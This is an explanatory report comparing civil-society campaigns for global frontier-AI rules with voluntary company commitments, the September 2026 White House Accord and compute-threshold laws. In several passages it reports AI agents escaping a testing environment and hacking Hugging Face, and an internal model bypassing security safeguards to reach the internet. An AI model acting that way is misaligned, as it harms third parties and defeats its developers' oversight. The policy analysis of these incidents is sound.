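# Civil-society calls for global regulation of frontier AI, compared with what governments have done

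## What frontier AI is and who is asking for global rules

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Current examples include OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which write text and software, analyse documents and increasingly operate computers with little supervision. Since 2023 a growing number of organisations have asked governments to adopt international rules for these models. Most of these organisations belong to civil society, meaning organisations and networks outside government and business, such as campaign groups, rights organisations and scientific associations. Some want compulsory accident reports, and others want a worldwide halt to development.

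### How developers build and release a frontier model

A frontier model begins as a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called weights. In the first stage of training, the developer has the network repeatedly predict the next fragment of an enormous body of text, often along with images and sound. After each guess, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make a better guess more likely next time. In a second stage, the developer rewards helpful answers and success at tasks such as repairing a faulty program. Engineers do not program the resulting abilities directly, so they cannot tell from the design what a new model will be able to do and have to test it.

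Many companies then keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface, which lets them monitor use and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall those copies.

AI models can cause serious trouble before either kind of release. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its AI agents (models that carry out tasks through software tools) had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. A rule that applied only from the day of public release would not have covered that test.

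Nearly all frontier models come from a handful of companies in the United States and China, mainly because of cost. A large training run occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the developer also pays for the data centre, electricity, failed experiments and scarce, highly paid engineers. American companies own much of the world's computing capacity and have the easiest access to investors. China has large internet companies with their own data centres, many trained engineers and state support, although American export controls restrict the chips its developers can buy. Universities and smaller countries can study and adapt frontier models but can rarely afford to train one. The American and Chinese governments could therefore regulate almost every frontier developer between them, and a global agreement that didn't include them would reach very few.

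### The terms of the debate

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It does not measure how effectively the developer used those operations. Some laws impose duties above a set amount of training compute because a company can calculate the figure in advance.

A *voluntary commitment* is a company's promise about safety that no law obliges it to make or keep. A *binding rule* is an obligation in a law or treaty, with a legal consequence for breaking it. A café that breaks a promise to buy only free-range eggs may annoy its customers, but an inspector can close it if its kitchen is dirty. Both kinds exist for AI. Six companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that has no formal enforcement mechanism, as *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*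 (2026) notes, whereas the European Union's AI Act is law.

A *moratorium* is a halt that lasts until stated conditions are met. A *prohibition* is a ban with no scheduled end, though it may include conditions for lifting it. A moratorium with conditions that nobody can meet has the same effect as a prohibition. A *red line* is narrower and rules out one specific use or behaviour, whatever system produces it, just as the law against drunk driving applies to every make of car.

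### The groups and what they work on

The most persistent campaigners fear that AI could cause human extinction. Their main concern is superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The largest of these groups is the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which was founded in 2014, has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe, and also works on biotechnology and nuclear weapons. In September 2026, its president, Anthony Aguirre, asked every country to license AI developers and halt the most dangerous lines of work (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*).

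ControlAI, a non-profit with British and American arms, concentrates on legislators. Its leaders want an international prohibition on superintelligence. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, reports more than 300 meetings with lawmakers and 120 public supporters of the group's campaign statement. These are the campaign's own figures, and they measure access and endorsements rather than legislation. On its *About Us* page, ControlAI also claims to have written draft bills for both Britain and the United States. According to TIME, it wrote the British bill of September 2026 but only consulted on the American one.

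The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, did theoretical research on AI for many years and now argues publicly for stopping the AI race. Its best-known figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares has since found lawmakers much easier to reach. He told a journalist that about six members of Congress dropped in on a meeting he had planned with one. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this account in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*.

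Other groups hold street protests. PauseAI began with volunteers and became a Dutch foundation in February 2024, with chapters in several countries. Stop AI, based in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban and has blocked the entrances of OpenAI's offices. A separate movement, Stop The AI Race, held rallies in about twenty cities on 14 November 2026. The crowds remain small. TVN-2's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* put attendance at about 150 in San Francisco and a hundred in Paris, while Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported hundreds at a PauseAI march in London. Turnout probably understates the sympathy for these groups. The American pollster David Shor found that large majorities in both parties support immediate government action on AI. But voters ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues in importance, so the sympathy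 may not yet change many votes.

Human-rights and digital-rights networks reached similar demands from different concerns. IFEX links organisations that defend freedom of expression. Access Now works against surveillance and internet shutdowns, the Association for Progressive Communications promotes internet access as a means to social justice, and the Business and Human Rights Centre tracks how companies treat people and presses companies to answer allegations of abuse. In September 2026, IFEX members and other organisations issued a joint call for a global moratorium on frontier AI. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) contains the full text. More than 60 organisations and experts signed, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

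That joint call mentions extinction in one sentence and focuses on harms its signatories say they have already documented, including fraud, surveillance, misinformation and the loss of entry-level jobs. ControlAI deliberately talks to lawmakers only about extinction, because Miotti and colleagues argue that a vague dislike of AI produces half-measures. The disagreement matters in practice because a ban on superintelligence alone would not address most of the harms the rights groups list. The camps have still signed statements together. ControlAI, PauseAI and FLI all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

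Scientists mostly act through open letters. In October 2026, 463 of them from 34 countries asked for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can carry out cyberattacks, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, signed. LeCun did not, and he regards the recent incidents as engineering failures rather than evidence of an existential risk.

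Some groups work mainly on domestic law. Encode, which began as a youth organisation, co-sponsored California's 2025 transparency law for frontier AI developers. Such campaigns seldom call for a treaty, but because many of the leading companies have their headquarters in California, a law there can affect users everywhere.

Two groups outside civil society have made similar requests. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. They know the technology from the inside, but those companies pay their salaries. Twenty-two political leaders called on 21 September for independent testing and asked UN members to explore a new international institution, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*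 (2026). The leaders of the United States and China were not among them. Unlike campaigners, heads of government can propose at home much of what they are asking for.

### Who pays for the campaigns

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has published the fullest financial accounts. According to its *Finances* page, Elon Musk paid for its first research grants soon after 2014, and its largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Buterin's 2021 gift raised FLI's revenue from $482,479 in 2020 to about $549.5 million in 2021, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*. Part of the gift serves as an endowment. In 2025 FLI spent $46.2 million, including $26.7 million in grants to other charitable organisations. It refuses money from governments, large technology companies and any company trying to build human-level AI, and it says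 Buterin has no part in its decisions.

Jaan Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype, co-founded FLI and was formerly an investor director of the AI company DeepMind, according to SCAI's conference profile *Jaan Tallinn*. He still sits on FLI's five-member board and has donated to FLI. He and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz also fund research into whether advanced AI could threaten humanity, according to Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026).

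Much less is public about ControlAI. It listed donations as its main source of funds for February to December 2025 in the German parliament's lobby register. The newsletter writer Sayer Ji, a hostile critic, claims in *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* (2026) that ControlAI's only publicly named funder is the man who led Anthropic's first large investment round. That description fits Tallinn. The claim deserves some caution because it rests on a single newsletter, and Ji had to correct his own headline about ControlAI's role. Even if it is right, a ban on superintelligence would be an odd way to protect a stake in a company that is trying to build very powerful AI, but it is still fair for the public to know about a donor's holdings.

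PauseAI runs on much less money and spends its donations on local chapters, protests and stipends for volunteers, according to its donation page. The rights networks depend mostly on charitable foundations and, in many cases, government aid agencies, a source FLI rules out.

Leading the Future, an American political committee that opposes restrictive AI rules, received $25 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, and a combined $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The $50 million alone is more than FLI spent in 2025. But by October 2026, Leading the Future had reported a quarter without new donations, and committees in favour of AI safety rules had become a major source of election money, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading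 the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026).

### The main calls, March 2023 to December 2026

- March 2023: FLI publishes an open letter for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4.
- May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, issues a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
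- March 2024: Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing propose red lines for AI development.
- September 2025: the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announces the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations, with over 200 prominent backers, as told in CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*.
- October 2025: FLI launches a statement for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.
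- March 2026: unions, faith groups and AI campaigners endorse the Pro-Human AI Declaration.
- May 2026: MIRI publishes a draft international agreement inspired by the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to TVN-2.
- 29 September 2026: IFEX members and other groups call for a global moratorium on frontier AI.
- 13 October 2026: the 463 scientists ask for an international body on containment.
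- 14 November 2026: Stop The AI Race demands a treaty between the United States and China to ban superintelligence.
- End of December 2026: the deadline that backers of the Red Lines call set for international action.

### Five questions for any rule

The letter of March 2023 was precise about which models it covered and what developers should stop doing. For the pause itself it named no inspector, no penalty and no administering body, and no major developer paused in response. A rule that governments could enforce would have to answer five questions:

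1. What does the rule cover: a class of models, a type of developer, or a particular use or behaviour?
2. What must the people responsible do, or stop doing, and at what point in a model's development?
3. Who checks that they have done it, and what access do the inspectors have?
4. What penalty follows a violation, and does it fall on the company, its executives or a state?
5. Who administers the rule: a national regulator, a group of governments or a new international body?

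## Why campaigners reject voluntary commitments

Four months after the open letter of March 2023 called for a pause, seven American AI companies made milder safety promises to the White House. Companies made further promises at a summit in Seoul in 2024 and to President Donald Trump in September 2026. Campaigners consider these promises a poor substitute for law. In the statement that Media Rights Agenda published, the rights groups calling for a moratorium complained that companies return to accelerated development after each warning while governments are still discussing future rules.

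Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI companies compete, so a company that takes extra time over safety loses ground to one that doesn't.
2. A company can withdraw a voluntary promise once keeping it becomes expensive.
3. People outside the company can't check whether it is keeping the promise.
4. If something goes wrong, much of the harm falls on people who never agreed to the risk.

### The price of caution

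Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a rough idea of how far a delay can set a company back against its competitors. On 30 November 2026 he announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI had paused much of its own training in September and also reported a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

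Companies have an interest in describing their restraint as a sacrifice, but investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose more than 10% during trading on the day it announced the delay, although they were recovering from a slide the week before, so the delay may have had little to do with the rise. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, thinks slower development would suit the companies, because each new model costs far more than the last and investors would find the route to profit easier to see. Even if a slowdown that every company joins could be profitable, a company that slows down by itself may lose customers to its rivals.

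Amodei believes competition can also raise standards. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. Similarly, in September 2026 Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised the same, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But a company probably gives up much less by admitting evaluators than by postponing a training run for six weeks, so the example doesn't show that rivals would copy a delay.

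### Promises that companies withdrew

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included xAI, Mistral of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu of China, as well as the leading American developers. Each promised to set a threshold for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that threshold. Few voluntary commitments have gone further, but each company set its own threshold and could change it.

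Some companies have dropped their voluntary commitments. Anthropic had pledged in its own safety policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In a race where leads last a few months, that exception could apply most of the time.

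In July 2026 FLI reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned internal limits at which they had said they would stop (민, 2026, *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴*). All four companies had signed the Seoul commitments. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the evaluators accused them of "moving the goalposts". FLI fears that each retreat pressures other companies to lower their standards too.

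A company that withdraws a pledge may still act cautiously. Anthropic postponed its next training run nine months after it gave up its promise to pause. Governments also reverse their decisions. Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, while nobody formally cancelled the voluntary commitments that companies had made to the Biden administration. Legislation is harder to undo than a company pledge or an executive order, because lawmakers have to vote publicly to change it and the companies it binds have no vote.

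### What outsiders could verify

The White House commitments of 2023 have the best-documented record. Eight more companies joined the original seven that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They made eight promises:

- to test their models by attacking them, a practice called red-teaming;
- to share information about risks with governments and each other;
- to protect model weights from theft;
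- to reward outsiders who report weaknesses;
- to label sound and images made with AI;
- to publish what their models can and can't do;
- to research risks to society;
- to apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

The White House created no mechanism to monitor the commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, therefore tried to work out how far the companies had kept them. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect threats from its own staff. They searched material the companies had published by the end of 2024 and awarded a point only where a document gave enough evidence. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

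OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored 13%, and the average was 53%. Companies did worst on the promise to protect model weights. The paper gives the average for that promise as 17% in one place and 23% in another, apparently because the text lists the software company Palantir at zero and the table gives it full marks. Companies scored 92% on labelling sound and images, but some earned those points because they don't make models that generate them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models.

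The companies did not necessarily break almost half of their promises. Apart from the commitment to public reporting, they had never agreed to publish evidence, and a company has good reason to keep secret how it protects its model weights. The average also includes many firms that don't train frontier models. The six large developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

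Some of the promises were also too vague to test properly. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child abuse material. Companies could also earn points for things they would have done anyway. For example, all sixteen described what their models can do, which they also do to sell them.

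Still, the study supports the campaigners' complaint that outsiders can't check whether companies keep their commitments. Nearly eighteen months after the first companies signed, researchers who had gone through hundreds of documents could not confirm almost half of the promised actions. Wang and colleagues recommend precise wording, different duties for different kinds of company, and regular public reports. They don't conclude that only law will work, and they note that little evidence so far compares voluntary and compulsory rules.

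### FLI's report card

For the Summer 2026 edition of FLI's AI Safety Index, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. They used public data and companies' survey answers, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral were among those that failed.

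FLI has a conflict of interest because bad grades for the companies help its campaign against superintelligence. Outside experts assign the grades, which limits FLI's influence over individual scores, but FLI runs the project and decides what to measure. All nine companies did badly in the existential safety category, which concerns a danger that FLI thinks companies should not be creating.

Missing survey responses and differences in business model also complicate the grades. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, so the experts had less information about them. Mistral objected that the framework doesn't suit companies that publish their models' weights. The objection has some merit, since a developer can't monitor how people use a model on their own computers, although FLI would presumably reply that this is part of the danger.

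The index is most useful for its documentary findings, because anyone can compare an old safety policy with its replacement, whatever they think of FLI. The letter grades deserve less weight, and the difference between a C and a C+ probably means very little.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its core is what the signatories call four layers of controls and audits. The promises in the table follow the text in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*.

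| Clause | What each company promises | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | To develop its technology safely and in a way that builds trust | What counts as safe |
| Layer 1: internal controls | To monitor models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to ensure that they don't hack other systems | How much danger would oblige the company to stop |
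| Layer 2: internal team | To have staff check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Whether the team can overrule managers who want to release a model |
| Layer 3: external auditor | To have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work as intended | Who picks the auditor, and which standards apply |
| Layer 4: board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and make sure that problems are fixed | Whether the government or the public ever sees the reports |
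| Shared standards | To meet the other companies regularly and update best practices | Any deadline, or what happens if they disagree |
| Future law | To carry out the controls and audits whether or not a law requires them | Which parts should become law, and when |

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in some ways. The 2023 promise of outside red-teaming applied to major public releases, whereas the accord also covers training. That matters because the Hugging Face break-in began in a test. The accord also gives outside auditors and company directors a formal role.

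The accord's weakest clause may be the one on auditors. They are to assess whether a company's controls work as intended, but the company decides what the controls are intended to do, so weak controls could pass. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord sets no common testing method, and it contains no penalty or enforcement mechanism, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). A company that told customers about audits it never held could still face trouble under American consumer law, which forbids deceptive claims, but it could quietly leave the accord without that risk.

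Trump called the accord "morally binding" and likened it to a constitution, while House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers it a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves important questions unanswered (Londono, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Compared with what Wang and colleagues had recommended a year earlier, its main omission is public reporting, so a researcher trying to score the six companies in 2028 would have the same trouble as before.

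### Who accepted the risk

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they harmed a company that had not agreed to take part in the test. Economists call this an externality, because part of the harm from one party's risky choice falls on another. The rights groups conclude that a few private companies should not decide how much danger the public must accept. They want standards closer to those for medicines and aircraft, which manufacturers can't sell until a regulator approves them.

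Liability law already makes whoever caused the damage pay part of the cost. Amodei wants to preserve it and would have companies pay for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, but he doesn't think liability is enough by itself. Although a court can award a company damages for a break-in, nobody could collect them after a catastrophe on the scale that FLI and ControlAI fear.

It is harder to say whether the public has consented. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the US government openly prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Americans elected that government, which might count as consent on their behalf, though few of them can have voted on this issue. People in other countries had no say. But a slowdown would also harm people who didn't choose it, such as patients waiting for a drug that AI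 could help to find. The argument is therefore a good reason for public institutions to make the decision, but it doesn't settle how strict they should be.

### What companies can do without a law

The best argument for voluntary measures is that nobody yet knows how to write good rules. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, made it in December 2024 (Karnofsky, 2024, *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*). He thought that thorough research on AI risks could take decades and that regulation before then might be misguided. He proposed that companies treat safety policies like software, releasing an early version and then finding its faults and improving it.

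Many companies had already adopted what he calls if-then commitments, of the form "if a model can do this, then we will take these precautions". He described them as often vague and lightly justified, and expected companies to revise them frequently. On this view, a changed policy is not necessarily a broken promise. That is a fair defence when a company has learned something new about the risk, but a less convincing one for Anthropic's decision in February, because the new exception depends on how close a competitor is, not on how dangerous the model is.

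Company staff also know things that officials don't, since they see a model months before anyone else, and they can change a training run the same afternoon. Legislatures are much slower. In June 2026, Amodei compared them to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello (Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*).

Events in late 2026 strengthened the case against voluntary commitments. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and accessed the internet. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Both decisions were expensive and, as Grande (2026) notes in *Anthropic,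 OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, voluntary.

Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run from November to January to improve the model's security and its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted the delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was transferring more than a hundred others. It said it would wait longer if the improvements were still inadequate in January.

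Anthropic also began a trial rule. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its staff may not use that model to make future models more capable, though they may use it for safety research. The rule is meant to give people time to study a new model before it helps build its successor.

These pauses had limits. Smaller research projects continued at Anthropic. Both companies kept releasing frontier models during the autumn, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Each company chose what to pause and will decide for itself when it has done enough. The campaigners were wrong if they thought companies would never give up time or money without a law. But two companies slowed down for a while and a third kept going, which is roughly what the argument from competition predicts.

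### Why company leaders also want binding limits

People who work at AI companies increasingly ask for government action. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July wanted an international effort that no employer could arrange alone. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three stages: independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among companies in the United States and other democracies, and eventually some international coordination that includes China.

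Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal. Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". According to Alberto, the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's development and keep American dominance. The companies could carry out only the first stage on their own.

His second essay, on 30 November, was addressed more directly to Congress. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

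1. A company must assess the risks when it starts training a new frontier model, when it starts using it internally and when it releases it. It must also disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or a third party with government approval, must test and audit models. Officials can block training, internal use or release if the risk to society is unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators must have access close to that of employees.
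4. A company must wait about 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the agency can extend the wait.
5. Officials can block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a set level of capability without safeguards to match.

Amodei would let American states adopt stricter rules in most areas. He opposes a full halt, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He would let the responsible agency decide which companies and capabilities the rules cover, so it's hard to tell how strict they would be in practice.

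Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal. They want flexible limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Before moving to the next level, a developer would have to show reliable safeguards, beginning with evidence that people can see and understand what the model is doing. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Altman and Pachocki had earlier called for an international body that could slow frontier development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. However, UA.News points out that the November essay does not explain the government's role or what would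 happen to a company that broke the limits. Until OpenAI explains both, its proposal is closer to an industry standard than to a binding rule.

A law would protect a careful company from a faster rival, and OpenAI gives this as a reason for common standards. A law would also remove the risk that a court would treat an agreement between competitors to slow down as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

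Critics suspect self-interest. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a start-up that makes AI video, argues that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules and then shut out everyone else. He also asks who would oversee the regulators. The suspicion is reasonable, particularly as Anthropic had just sold shares to the public and was lobbying for its own draft bill. Brockman was a major donor to Leading the Future, which opposes restrictive rules. The economist Alex Tabarrok is less worried, because industries usually capture their regulators slowly and out of sight, whereas AI policy has become the subject of loud public debate. In any case, a company's motives matter less than the text of the law. A rule that applies only at the frontier would burden Anthropic and OpenAI long before it affected a small start-up.

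Mowshowitz, who supports regulation, doubts that risk reports and audits will have much force if a company wants to evade them. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's transparency law and kept another for its own purposes. He adds that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. A binding rule can therefore fail in some of the same ways as a voluntary commitment if inspectors lack enough access or authority.

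ControlAI rejects pacing for a different reason. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, replied to the company leaders in September that slowing down would not reduce the threat of extinction, because the danger comes from superintelligence itself, however long it takes to arrive (Miotti, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*).

Miotti's "nothing" is too strong. Extra time would help if researchers used it to learn how to control more capable models, and it would give governments longer to agree on the ban he wants. His objection also fits Amodei's September essay better than Amodei's November principles, which would let officials stop an unsafe model altogether. But if nobody can ever make a superintelligence safe, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days only postpones the disaster. Amodei thinks careful companies can make the risks very small, though he has not shown that they can.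 Under a law built on his principles, officials would still have to judge, one model at a time, whether a company had done so.

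## Which systems and developers the rules would cover

Laws and proposals on frontier AI define their scope using four kinds of criteria: how much compute was used in training, what a model can do in testing, how much harm it could cause, and how large its developer is. Several combine two of these.

The rights groups' joint statement of September 2026 uses potential harm to determine which systems the rules should cover. MIRI's draft treaty, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is built around limits on compute. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would also pause work on advanced AI, and its sponsors define advanced AI by compute (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI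 and jail violators*). After the pause, developers would need federal approval to deploy such a system (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). An earlier American bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, sets a higher compute threshold for a proposed federal evaluation programme.

The European Union, California and New York have laws on frontier AI, although New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also adopted a law, which combines a compute test with a revenue test to determine which developers it covers.

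| Text | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | Campaigners' demand | "advanced or autonomous AI models" with "the potential to cause severe or widespread harm to humans" |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Draft | Bans training above 10^24 FLOP, and further training of older models above 10^23; requires approval above 10^22 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | US bill | Pauses work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations |
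| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | US bill | Systems trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than" 10^26 operations |
| EU AI Act | Law | Presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Law | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; extra duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
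| New York's RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | The same compute and revenue tests as California |

The number 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Each step up in the exponent is a tenfold increase, so the Californian rules start at ten times as much training computation as the European ones.

### Training compute

Developers can estimate the training compute of most current models with a short formula:

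training compute ≈ 6 × weights used per token × number of tokens

A token is a fragment of text, such as a short word or part of a longer one. For each weight and token, the computer performs about two operations to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the weight. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 14.8 trillion tokens, using about 37 billion weights for each. Multiplying those two numbers by six gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 3 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues report.

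The developer chooses both numbers before training starts, so it usually knows months ahead whether a model will cross a limit. California's definition includes developers that have begun a training run and intend to pass 10^26. In the EU, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. They compare their limits to a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A numerical limit leaves governments less room to argue about whether someone exceeded it, though they can still dispute the number itself.

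The proposals differ on how much compute to allow. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, only four of which specify compute limits. The ban proposed by Scher and colleagues at MIRI starts at 10^24 FLOP, the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues at 10^25, and those by Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and Anthony Aguirre of FLI at 10^27, a thousand times MIRI's limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they consider it much worse to set the limit too high than too low. Miotti and Aguirre would regulate models from 10^25 FLOP but ban them only from 10^27.

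A company can avoid a 10^25 FLOP limit by stopping training at 9.9 × 10^24 or by shifting work into stages that the rule doesn't count. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes a disagreement over whether to count only pretraining or also later training and the compute used to run the model. If a company uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining and another 2 × 10^24 for later improvements, the total exceeds the limit, but a rule that counted only pretraining would not cover the model. California counts the developer's later training as well.

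Distillation creates a bigger gap, because a developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one and give it some of the same abilities for much less compute. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Aguirre proposes adding the large model's training compute to the small one's total. A small model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP on the answers of a 5 × 10^26 FLOP model would then count as 5.02 × 10^26 FLOP. The rule would be hard to apply if the large model belonged to a competitor, which might not have published its training compute or might not even know that anyone had copied its model's answers.

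Many chips work faster with less precise numbers, and a developer could use lower precision to make its total operations look smaller. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues therefore counts either the actual operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

Better prompts or tools can make a finished model more useful without changing its weights, so limits on training compute don't cover them. Aguirre therefore suggests a separate limit on the speed of the computers that run a model. His example is 10^20 operations a second, roughly what 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do at full speed. This cap would limit how much work an AI can do at once, but a smaller number of very capable agents could still cause serious damage.

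### Tested capability

A capability threshold applies a rule to a model that can do a particular thing, such as carry out a cyberattack unaided. To test for this, a developer might give the model a copy of a company's network and see whether it can break in. The developer can't run the test until the model is at least partly trained. Testing unfinished versions gives earlier warning, but by the time one passes, the developer already has a model with the dangerous ability.

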